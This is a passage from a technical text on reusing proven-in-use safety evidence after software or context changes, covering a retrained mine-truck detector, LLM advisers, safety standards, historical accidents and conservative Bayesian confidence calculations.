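| People come into a truck's path about twice per thousand hours | None, if people behave as before | Keep |
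| The detector reports a person in time | Weights, threshold, training data | Discard the count, keep the images |
| The stopping system brakes when the detector misses someone | Which people the detector misses | Discount |
| The truck has at most one dangerous failure per million hours | All of those above | Discount |
| Control-room staff stop a truck by radio if all else fails | Human role | Discard |

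The stopping system is the easiest to misjudge because nobody changed it, but its record covers only the original detector's misses. The number of control-room staff does not affect the claim about dangerous failures, because the mine's definition of them leaves out human intervention, but it would affect any claim about injuries. This procedure only identifies which claims need a calculation of how much a discounted record should still count.

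When engineers cannot tell whether a difference affects a claim, they should assume that it does. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count of operating hours unless whoever wants to keep the earlier hours can justify why the change does not invalidate them.

### Why retraining is hard to confine

In conventional software, an engineer can change the rule for reflective signs without changing the rule for people. A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so training that corrects its response to one kind of object also shifts its response to others.

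A detector with only two weights is enough to show the effect. It rates how upright an object's outline is and how bright its surface is, each from 0 to 1, and reports a person if the weighted sum is at least 0.5. The original weights are 0.7 for outline and 0.6 for brightness. The trucks keep stopping for reflective signs, so the engineers retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of signs, and the weight for brightness falls to 0.4.

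| Object | Outline | Brightness | Original score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective sign | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Worker standing in a bright vest | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Worker crouching in a dusty vest | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The retrained detector ignores the sign and still reports the standing worker, but it no longer reports the crouching one, although the new pictures contained no crouching workers. A real network has millions of weights and could learn to tell signs from crouching workers if its training data required the distinction. Engineers can mix old images into the new training data to preserve what the network already does well, but this protects only the kinds of scene in those images. They can also freeze most of the weights and retrain the rest, but if every image still passes through the retrained part, any output can change.

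Average test scores may not show any of this. Suppose the original and retrained detectors each miss 100 people in the same 10,000 test images, and 60 of those misses are the same. Their scores are identical, but the retrained detector misses 40 people whom the original found. The engineers therefore have to compare the two detectors image by image.

A detector that misses fewer people can still make the truck more dangerous. Suppose the original detector missed one person in 100 and the stopping system caught 99 per cent of those misses, so the truck failed once in 10,000 encounters. The retrained detector misses only one person in 200, but half of its misses now occur in thick dust, where the stopping system catches only 90 per cent. The stopping system still catches 99 per cent of the other misses, so it fails on 5.5 per cent of misses overall. The truck therefore fails about once in 3,600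 encounters, nearly three times as often as before.

The old record is still useful here. If the mine kept the images from the original detector's 2,400 or so encounters with people, it can run the retrained detector on all of them and examine each encounter that the original caught and the new one misses. This check has two weaknesses. The mine added some of its own images to the training data, and any encounter among them is no longer a fair test. The images were also recorded while the original detector was influencing the truck's speed. With a detector that reports a person later, the truck would have come closer to the person, and its cameras would have recorded different images.

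### A language model that advises operators

When a large language model advises control-room operators, its weights may change less often than any other part of the system. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) describes an assessment as covering a configuration that includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every question), the decoding settings that control how the model picks words, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing.

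Changes to the retrieval system, the filters or the model routing can each alter the advice without any retraining. If an operator asks when to start a second pump and the retrieval system finds last year's manual, the model may give last year's pressure limit. A new filter might block an answer about bypassing a valve because it resembles a dangerous request. The provider might start routing short questions, which operators tend to ask in an emergency, to a smaller, cheaper model.

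Even a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This is a worst case from a test with a few worked examples in each prompt, and it does not show how often real users would encounter such differences. The result is still reason enough to treat a reworded system prompt as a configuration change.

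Zhao distinguishes changes to the service from changes in how people use it and in how assessors judge it, because each invalidates a different part of the assessment. For a plant, that could mean the following:

| Change | What the plant has to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights, prompt, documents, filter or routing rule | Tests of the advice itself |
| Operators start asking different questions, for example in winter | The weight given to each kind of question in the overall result |
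| Reviewers adopt new rules for what counts as bad advice | The judgements on past answers |

A change in use alone can have a large effect. In one evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. By a simple weighted average, a user whose questions were 80 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would see about 84 per cent correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 62 per cent.

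The record also depends on the operators, who reject some of the bad advice. Zhou and colleagues, also cited by Zhao, compared several families of models and found that versions adapted to follow instructions were correct more often. These versions also declined fewer questions and gave plausible but wrong answers more often, and people overlooked some of the errors. A plant that upgrades its model may therefore see fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder for operators to catch, so it should not reuse its old evidence on how well operators catch them.

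Many plants would use a model hosted by an outside provider, who can change it without notice. Chen and colleagues documented substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Unless the provider can fix the version and identify every component, the plant cannot tell which configuration its record covers. Zhao's article is a research agenda with an invented customer-support example, and it addresses reliability rather than safety. But its list of components does not depend on that example, and a plant can start logging those components now.

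The human role can also change while the software stays the same. The SafeCap tool checks railway signalling programs. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) argues that using it as an adviser is not a significant change for safety, because the proven manual checks remain in place. Replacing some of those checks with the tool would need its own safety case. This distinction is sound as long as staff check as carefully as they did before they had the tool.

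### What the standards require

Several safety standards have rules for deciding when past use counts as evidence. Their statistical basis is a constant failure rate, which is also the basis of the formula 3.0/T. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that software can have such a rate if it contains many faults, each of which causes failures rarely and independently of the others. A theorem by Grigelionis shows that the combined failures then occur at random at a constant average rate, even if the failures from each fault follow some other pattern.

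The record still applies only while the component has the same faults and its surroundings trigger them as often as before. Fixing a bug or retraining a network changes the faults, and moving to a new site changes how often they are triggered. Schäbe and Braband conclude that engineers should usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix.

Some standards apply this principle more strictly than others. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, EN 50129 covers railway signalling, and DO-178C covers aircraft software.

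| Standard | Required similarity | Required exposure | Confidence | After a modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | "Sufficiently similar" use | Depends on the safety level, and at least a year | 95% or 99% | Software and processor should be unchanged |
| IEC 61511 | Similar operating environment | No fixed number of hours | None fixed for software | The user reassesses the evidence |
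| ISO 26262 (2018) | Identical, or very nearly so, in design and use | 1.2 billion hours at the highest level | 70% | Change analysis |
| EN 50129 (2003) | Not explained | 1 million hours and two years for the two highest levels | None given | Detailed records of even minor changes |
| DO-178C (2011) | Relevant environment, inputs and operating modes | Agreed with the authority | Agreed with the authority, for example 95% | Analysis of whether earlier hours still apply |

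IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For continuous operation, SIL 2 covers dangerous failure rates from one per ten million hours to one per million, so the mine's target is at the lenient end of the range. Supporting that target takes 3.0 million clean hours. The exposure table in the standard, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, gives 30 million for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, because it uses the strict end. The table is in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. A supplier and an assessor can therefore both cite SIL 2 and differ by a factor of ten in the evidence they expect.

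EN 50129's million hours provide much weaker statistical support. They give a 95% upper bound of three failures per million hours, while SIL 4 allows at most one per hundred million, a rate 300 times lower. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard recommends the million-hour figure without further explanation. The figure makes more sense as a minimum for supporting evidence than as proof of a failure rate. It comes from the 2003 edition, which the 2018 edition replaced.

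ISO 26262 requires far more hours but less confidence. For its highest level, the target is one observable incident per billion hours. Showing this with 70% confidence takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident (ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2), and 95% confidence would take 3.0 billion. A part fitted to two million cars that each drive 300 hours a year could accumulate 1.2 billion hours in two years, if nobody changed the part during that time. The standard's worked example (ISO, 2012) includes a change analysis before setting the target values.

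IEC 61511 leaves most of the judgement to the plant's owner. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) notes that IEC 61511, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 all refer to techniques such as field monitoring to collect statistical evidence on items for reuse.

Under DO-178C, an applicant can use service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives, but has to agree the method and the amount of history with the certification authority. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) compare the standard's conditions in the most detail in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that does not represent FAA policy. The applicant has to show that the software was under configuration control throughout the record, identify every change, and investigate whether the hours before each change still count. Code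 that was switched off during the record must stay off in the new use. The record also has to cover the relevant combinations of inputs.

DO-278A, a sister standard for air traffic systems on the ground, adds a condition that would be useful elsewhere. If something in the old installation kept abnormal inputs away from the software, the applicant must show that the new installation will do the same, or test the software with those inputs. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through the existing criteria end with engineers discarding the service history, often because nobody collected the required details.

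*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) considers proven-in-use arguments acceptable for learned components because many standards already accept them for other parts. But it says the software binary and the processor chip have to be completely identical. A network's weights determine what it does just as code does, so under this rule the mine's retrained detector would need a new operating record.

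Some of these rules are about to change. The vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-7 closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC, this edition rewrites the annex on proven in use with new explanations and examples. IEC also says that the new software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and that the first part clarifies how the standard's scope treats artificial intelligence. The 2010 edition remains in force until publication, expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

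In October 2026, ISO opened a ballot on a draft for road vehicles that keeps the proven-in-use argument. IEC published a new complete set of IEC 61511 in June 2026 (IEC, 2026). In aviation, DO-178C remains one acceptable means of compliance among others under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A report on product service history is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*.

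### Ladkin's criticism of "sufficiently similar"

Ladkin uses the case of a temperature sensor that failed after its supplier fitted new peripheral chips to criticize the wording of IEC 61508. The supplier had strong evidence that the new chips would execute every instruction exactly as the old ones had, and the heat at the new plant was within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could reasonably have called the new use "sufficiently similar". The sensor failed because of the combination of these differences, although each was acceptable on its own.

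Ladkin would replace "sufficiently similar" with three statistical conditions: an identical distribution of inputs, perfect failure detection and enough hours of operation. Supporting a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure. Ladkin gives the confidence as 90%, but the formula yields 95%. An identical distribution is a strict condition that no two plants will meet exactly, but engineers can measure how far apart the two distributions are, whereas "sufficiently similar" leaves the decision to the assessor's impression.

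In Ladkin's example, the supplier then corrects the error log, but Ladkin does not accept the repaired version as proven in use, because the old version failed in service. The supplier has to justify the new version by other means. It shows that the logging code and the temperature-processing code do not interfere with each other, and it uses static analysis and formal verification. It makes a proven-in-use claim only once the new version has itself run for 300,000 hours without a failure. The mine could likewise analyse its driving software separately from the detector, but it could not isolate the recognition of standing workers, because no separate part of the detector does this.

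The supplier, now with half a million clean hours and excellent logs, honestly tells a customer that its record cannot support a SIL 2 claim. A competitor with poorer logs and unchanged software wins the order by showing that it followed the prescribed development process, which the standard permits. Ladkin leaves open whether the competitor did anything wrong. The example shows that a company can lose business by examining its own record carefully, and an assessor should take into account the incentive not to do so.

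### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has another way of handling software that its makers expect to retrain. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

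1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review each one.
2. A modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

An update that fails its tests stays out of use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. The main advantage is that the manufacturer sets the pass marks before it has a new model it wants to release.

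A plan like this for the mine's detector might permit retraining on images from the mine's own roads but no change to the threshold. It might require the new detector to find everyone the old one found in a reserved set of past encounters. It could also require staged encounters with dummies. At two encounters per thousand hours, the target of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one failure in 2,000 encounters, if people on foot are the only hazard. About 6,000 encounters without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence. Staging that many would be a large but feasible programme, although dummies on a closed road are not a random sample of the people a truck will meet.

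Such a plan sets out when the mine may install a new detector, but it does not make the old detector's operating hours count as evidence for the new one. It also suits a diagnostic program, which a manufacturer can test on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses, better than a controller whose actions change what its cameras record next.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion, ran software from the successful Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 missions between 1988 and 2003, in which three rockets were lost for other reasons. Many of those missions came after the accident, so the record available in 1996 was shorter. Even all 116 missions, which they assume lasted an hour each, would only support a claimed failure rate of at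 most one in 39 hours.

More Ariane 4 missions would not have helped, because Ariane 5 flew differently. The inquiry board found that Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A value derived from this velocity grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit number. The programmers had protected four of seven such variables against this error. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that those three could not grow too large. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The faulty calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

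Daniels and Tudor describe the difference between the rockets as a small change in operational profile. It may have looked small in a description of the mission, but this variable differed by a factor of five. Assessing the change required comparing the range of values each input had taken on Ariane 4 with the range it would take on Ariane 5. According to the board, nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory before the flight, and simulations afterwards reproduced the failure.

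### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its software reused parts of the programs from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. According to Leveson and Turner's standard 1993 investigation, the Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that prevented dangerous settings. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the accidents, a Therac-20 user found one of the same software faults in that machine, where the hardware had kept it from harming anyone.

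The record of the earlier machines therefore covered the software and interlocks together. The engineers should have asked what had prevented harm when the software made a mistake, and whether the new machine still had it. The same questions would apply to the mine if it removed its stopping system.

The Therac-25 also had an operating record, which Schäbe and Braband estimate at about 50,000 treatments before the first accident. Counting each treatment as an operating hour, they still find the record far too short for even the lowest safety level. If 50,000 treatments pass without an overdose, the 95% upper bound on the overdose rate is about one in 16,700 treatments. They estimate that the machine had given about 100,000 treatments by the sixth accident, which is the same rate. On these rough figures, the clean record could not have ruled out the machine's eventual accident rate.

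One fault appeared only if an operator entered a certain sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and it took practice to type that fast. The operating profile changed as staff became more skilled, even though the machine stayed the same. A list of differences should therefore include how people's use of the system has changed since they were learning it.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an airliner with decades of service, and regulators certified it as a modification of the existing type. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. Two aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly activated MCAS.

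The older 737s provided a long record of how pilots deal with runaway movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. This record did not cover MCAS, which also changed during development. The first version worked only at high speed and needed two kinds of measurement to agree. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it relied on the angle-of-attack reading alone, and increased how far it could move the stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not tell airline pilots that the system existed.

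In its safety analysis of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating a sensor fault. In the accident flights, the false sensor reading set off several other warnings at once, so the pilots had far more to interpret. When Boeing gave MCAS more power, its engineers needed to ask what the system would do if its only sensor was wrong, and whether their evidence about pilots came from that situation.

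Daniels and Tudor point out that the MCAS software met its requirements and that the requirements were unsafe. Even a long operating record for the code would have been evidence only that it did what Boeing had specified. A faulty sensor exposed the unsafe requirements, and the MAX had been in airline service for about 17 months before the first crash.

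## Calculating how much old evidence carries over

The mine still has to calculate how far the original detector's 1.2 million hours count in favour of the retrained one. The engineers would be too optimistic if they used their current beliefs about the original trucks' failure rate as the prior for the retrained trucks and updated it with the 75,000 new hours. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is so even when they are certain that retraining did no harm, although the method then seems cautious because it gives the new detector no credit for any improvement.

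Suppose the engineers think the original trucks had either 10 dangerous failures per million hours or 0.1, with equal probability. If they apply these odds to the retrained trucks, a million clean hours by those trucks all but rule out the rate of 10, and the expected rate drops to 0.10 per million hours. Now suppose the engineers know that retraining would have reduced a rate of 10 to 1 and left a rate of 0.1 unchanged, so the new trucks are at least as good as the old ones in both cases. A million clean hours are much more likely at a rate of 1 than at a rate of 10, so the rate of 1 keeps a probability of 29 per cent, and the expected rate is 0.36. Allowing for the improvement makes the estimate worse because a clean run is weaker evidence against a mediocre system than against a bad one.

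The error can be large. In one example by Littlewood and colleagues, the old system fails on about one demand in a thousand on average, though that figure is quite uncertain, and the new system is certainly no worse. After the new system handles 100,000 demands without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000. The worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 2.6 in 100,000, nearly three times as high.

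### The no-worse claim

A better calculation starts from the probability, φ, that the engineers assign to the no-worse claim, which is that the changed system is at least as safe as the old one. In symbols, the claim is X_B ≤ X_A, where X_A and X_B are the old and new systems' unknown probabilities of failure per cycle.

Regulators already use claims of equivalence. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was, and the FDA has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But under these rules, an applicant either shows equivalence or fails to. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had expressed their belief in equivalence as a number.

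The claim supports very little on its own. Even if the old system is known to fail on exactly one demand in a thousand, a 90 per cent probability that the new system is no worse leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is worse, and a sceptic may assume that a worse system would fail on every demand. The expected failure probability is then about 10 per cent. A few successful demands on the new system rule out this extreme. In a similar example, ten demands without a failure lower the worst-case figure from 11 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a thousand lower it to about 0.1 per cent. It then stops falling, because the engineers have not suggested that the old system was better than that.

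### Two unknown failure probabilities

With two systems, the engineers need beliefs about pairs of failure probabilities. A square diagram helps, with the original trucks' failure probability along the bottom and the retrained trucks' up the side. Each point is one possible combination, and the no-worse claim holds on the diagonal and below it. Clean operation reduces the weight of each point by the chance that such a pair would have produced the two clean records:

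(1 − x_A)^(n_A) × (1 − x_B)^(n_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of clean cycles before and after the change. The engineers' beliefs determine how much probability lies in certain regions of the square but not how it is arranged within them. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable arrangement. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) found this arrangement for several sets of beliefs in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*.

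The mine's target of one dangerous failure per million hours is 5 in ten million cycles. Suppose the engineers are 80 per cent sure that the original trucks are ten times better than this, 80 per cent sure of the same for the retrained trucks, and 95 per cent sure of the no-worse claim. The sceptic then puts all the probability on four combinations:

| Original trucks | Retrained trucks | Prior probability | After both clean records |
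|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times better than the target | Ten times better than the target | 75% | 88.2% |
| Never fail | Just miss the target | 5% | 6.2% |
| Just miss the target | Just miss the target | 15% | 5.6% |
| Fail on every cycle | Ten times better than the target | 5% | 0 |

The retrained trucks meet the target in the first and last rows. With θ for the 80 per cent belief, ε for the tenfold better failure probability and p for the target, the confidence after any clean record is

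confidence = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) / [(φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) + (1 − φ)e^(−p·n_B) + (φ − θ)e^(−p(n_A + n_B))]

For the mine this is 88 per cent. It would be 81 per cent with only the retrained detector's 150,000 cycles, and 93 per cent if the engineers wrongly treated both records as coming from one system. The original detector's 2.4 million cycles therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.24 million further clean cycles with the retrained one, roughly half as many.

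The formula applies only if φ is at least as large as θ. If φ is smaller, the sceptic no longer needs the third row and can place every bad outcome in the second. For example, if the engineers are 70 per cent sure of the no-worse claim and 80 per cent sure of the tenfold better rate, the confidence falls to 74 per cent, which is lower than with no old record.

### When more clean operation lowers confidence

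The same formula has a stranger consequence. The table shows the confidence in the retrained trucks for different amounts of clean operation with the original detector, with everything else unchanged:

| Clean cycles with the original detector | Confidence that the retrained trucks meet the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2.4 million | 88.2% |
| 6.6 million | 91.2% |
| 20 million | 86% |
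| 100 million | 10% |

The drop after a single cycle comes from ruling out the possibility that the original trucks fail every time and the retrained ones are excellent. That possibility is absurd, but it counts in the retrained trucks' favour until the original trucks complete their first clean cycle.

The later decline comes from the second row of the earlier table, in which the original trucks never fail and the retrained ones just miss the target. The longer the original trucks run without failing, the more their record favours this row over the first, in which they fail occasionally. After 100 million cycles, the second row has nearly all the probability. Salako and colleagues find the same pattern for a self-driving car that moves to a new city, with a no-worse probability of 95 per cent. The old record helps most at about 460 million miles, and further miles weaken the case for the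 car.

This makes some sense if the no-worse claim is about types of product. Suppose a company knows that 95 per cent of systems built with its new method are no worse than a randomly chosen system built with the old method. If one old system turns out to be exceptionally good, the chance that its replacement will be at least as good is below 95 per cent. That is a reason to expect the replacement to be worse than the exceptional system, but not to expect it to miss its target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the sceptic's combination, and reply that none of the stated beliefs rules it out. An assessor who thinks it is absurd has to state a further belief that does rule it out, and have evidence for that belief.

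### Unconditional improvement

The missing belief is that the change is probably harmless, however good the old system was. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this unconditional improvement. It requires the probability φ that the new system is no worse than the old one to be the same whatever the old system's failure probability. The probability that retraining did no harm then stays at 95 per cent even after we learn that the original trucks were excellent.

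The paradox disappears, because the sceptic can no longer reserve the harmful changes for the case where the original trucks were perfect. As the old record grows without limit, the engineers become certain that the original trucks were at least ten times better than the target. The sceptic places them at exactly that rate. With probability φ the retrained trucks are there too, and with probability 1 − φ they just miss the target. The new record then decides between these two possibilities:

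confidence = φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)]

For the trucks, the favourable term is 0.95 × (1 − 0.00000005)^150,000 = 0.943, and the unfavourable term is 0.05 × (1 − 0.0000005)^150,000 = 0.046. The confidence is 0.943/0.989, or about 0.953. An unlimited record with the original detector therefore guarantees a confidence only slightly above the engineers' initial 0.95.

This is the formula for a single system with φ in place of θ. A very long old record replaces the question "how good is this design?" with the question "did the change do harm?", and from then on only new operation can raise the confidence:

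| Probability of the no-worse claim | Confidence with an unlimited old record and 150,000 new cycles | Clean hours with the retrained detector needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 81% | 1.73 million |
| 0.86 | 87% | 1.25 million |
| 0.90 | 91% | 830,000 |
| 0.95 | 95.3% | None |
| 0.99 | 99.1% | None |

The mine can't claim 0.953, though, because that figure assumes an unlimited old record and the mine's covers only 2.4 million cycles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove only the limiting case, but the guarantee for the mine's record can be bounded. It is at least the 88 per cent above, because unconditional improvement is a stronger belief than the ordinary no-worse claim. It can't exceed just under 90 per cent, because one prior that satisfies all the beliefs, including unconditional improvement, gives that figure. The same prior implies that the original detector would have needed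 at least nine million clean cycles, or about 15 years, before the guarantee could reach 95 per cent.

At the mine's scale, the choice between the two kinds of no-worse claim changes the confidence by at most two percentage points. The choice matters much more to an operator with a very long record, because the ordinary claim can then give a confidence close to zero.

### What could justify a probability of 0.95

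The result depends so heavily on φ that most of the work lies in defending it. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence and the claim that each supports:

| Change | No-worse claim it supports | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement built to the same specification by better methods | Ordinary | The old system was unusually good of its kind, or the new one unusually poor |
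| Repair of known defects | Unconditional | The repair introduces a new fault |
| An added, independent safety monitor | Unconditional | The addition interferes with the old system |
| Service after tests with a larger share of difficult demands | Unconditional | The testers misjudged which demands are difficult |
| A move to a site with fewer demands known to be stressful | Ordinary | The new site is hard on the system in some other way |

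The case for an added monitor is the strongest because it follows from logic. If the monitor can only add a stop, the new system fails only on demands where the old system would also have failed, so the total probability of failure can't rise, whatever it was before. Common experience also suggests that an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, whereas a learned component often fails more than its developers would like.

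Engineers usually retrain a detector to correct particular mistakes, but retraining can change its response to any image, whereas a repair to ordinary code leaves most of the program as it was. A retrained detector is therefore closer to a replacement built by similar or somewhat better methods than to a repair of known defects, and it supports only the ordinary claim. The mine's change supports an even weaker claim, because the engineers also raised the threshold for reporting a person to reduce needless stops. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety, and a higher threshold by itself can only make the detector miss more people. A probability of 0.95 would be hard to defend here unless the engineers restored the old threshold or showed that the new weights more than make up for the extra misses.

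The argument for the added monitor can also apply to a retrained detector. The mine could keep the original detector running beside the new one and slow the truck if either reports a person. Apart from faults in the connection between them, the truck would then fail to respond only where the original would also have failed. This arrangement needs more computing, and the truck would make every needless stop that either detector triggers, which is a drawback if the engineers retrained the detector partly to get rid of such stops.

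Otherwise φ has to come from the record of past changes. Salako et al. and Aghazadeh Chakherlou et al. would both base the doubt on how often similar changes that engineers also believed safe turned out to do harm. Suppose the manufacturer has made twenty comparable releases, all harmless. If the true share of harmless releases were 86 per cent, the chance of twenty in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. Twenty harmless releases therefore support a φ of only 0.86 at 95% confidence. Supporting 0.95 takes 59 releases if all are harmless, or 93 if one did harm. Supporting 0.99 takes 299, all harmless.

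An assessor could get a higher figure from the same twenty releases with the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.955. But that formula assumes that every possible share of harmful releases was equally likely beforehand, a convenient prior of the kind conservative methods are meant to avoid. The choice of figure has a large effect on the result. With 0.955 and a very long old record, the mine would already have its 95 per cent, while with 0.86 it would need 1.25 million clean hours on the retrained detector, more than four years of operation.

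Harmless releases are also hard to count. A release is harmless if it does not raise the failure rate, and an absence of accidents cannot show this. Trucks with ten times the target failure rate would have a 47 per cent chance of running for 75,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer would have to judge each past release by more frequent events, such as late detections of people, or by comparing the old and new detectors on the same images. It would also have to exclude releases that only changed a map or a menu. Few manufacturers are likely to have 59 retrainings that meet these conditions.

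When there is no usable history, Littlewood and colleagues suggest a cautious φ of 0.5 for bug fixes, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That is probably safe, but it does not help the mine, because the old record adds nothing until φ reaches the engineers' 80 per cent confidence in the design itself. The engineers also should not try several forms of the claim and keep the one with the best result, which Salako and colleagues call unethical and dangerous.

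### The same system in a new environment

The mathematics does not depend on what changed. It also applies if the trucks stay the same and the mine moves them to another pit, provided that the engineers can give a probability that the new pit is no harder on the trucks than the old one. The Ariane 5's engineers, for example, in effect believed that the new rocket's flight would be no more demanding for its guidance unit than the old rocket's had been, and as Littlewood and colleagues note, they were mistaken.

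*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a driverless car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. The researchers count scenarios, each a short stretch of driving, and suppose that 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones are adverse. On that basis, they put the probability that summer is no worse at 0.9. They are also 80 per cent sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and want to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

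They report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises the confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. They estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios substitute for about 120 new ones, and that the benefit levels off as winter driving accumulates.

The study leaves out its proof, plots the results only up to 1,000 old scenarios, and uses the ordinary no-worse claim rather than unconditional improvement. Recalculating the sceptic's four combinations for the trucks with the study's own beliefs gives a confidence of 0.847 at 1,000 winter scenarios, so the reported 0.899 cannot be the lowest value consistent with those beliefs. Instead of levelling off for good, the confidence peaks at about 0.858 near 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines, as it did for the trucks. The exchange rate is more reliable, since both calculations make an old scenario worth a modest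 fraction of a new one. In the recalculation, 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 160 new ones.

The step from the share of adverse scenarios to a probability of 0.9 is the weakest part of the example. If the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 100,000, it fails in about 1.5 scenarios per 10,000 in winter and 1.0 in summer. But if there are more cyclists in summer and the car then fails in one ordinary scenario in 10,000, its summer failure rate is 1.8 per 10,000, which is higher than in winter even though fewer scenarios are adverse. Comparing the shares is enough only if the car is no more likely to fail in each kind of scenario than it was before.

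### When only the mix of conditions changes

Sometimes the engineers can defend the claim that the trucks are the same, that a loaded truck behaves in heavy rain as it always did, and that only the amount of rain has changed. For such cases, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a clean record for a new operating profile without prior beliefs or a no-worse claim.

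They divide demands into classes that do not overlap. Let n_i be the number of clean demands of class i in the record, and p_i the share of that class in future use. The record is compatible with many combinations of failure probabilities, as long as the chance of no failures stays above 5 per cent. The worst combination puts all the failures in the class that is most common in future use relative to its past testing. The 95% bound is therefore

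bound = 3.0 × the largest value of p_i/n_i

If future use matches the record, p_i/n_i is the same for every class and the bound is the usual 3.0 divided by the total number of demands. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by the largest factor by which any class's share increases. Suppose a tenth of the original detector's cycles were in heavy rain, and the mine moves the same trucks to a site where three tenths are. The bound rises from 2.5 to 7.5 dangerous failures per million hours, even though the other cycles became easier.

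Rare classes cause the most trouble. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which supports a bound of one failure in 1,000 demands. Only six of the tests belong to the rarest class:

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share in new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
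| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

The formula gives a new bound of about 51 failures in 1,000 demands. An exact calculation gives 40, so the formula is slightly pessimistic, because it simplifies the mathematics. The bound has still grown 40-fold, although nine tenths of the demands are unchanged. An older formula by Ehrenberger, which averages over the classes instead of taking the worst one, gives a much lower, unsafe answer in the same example.

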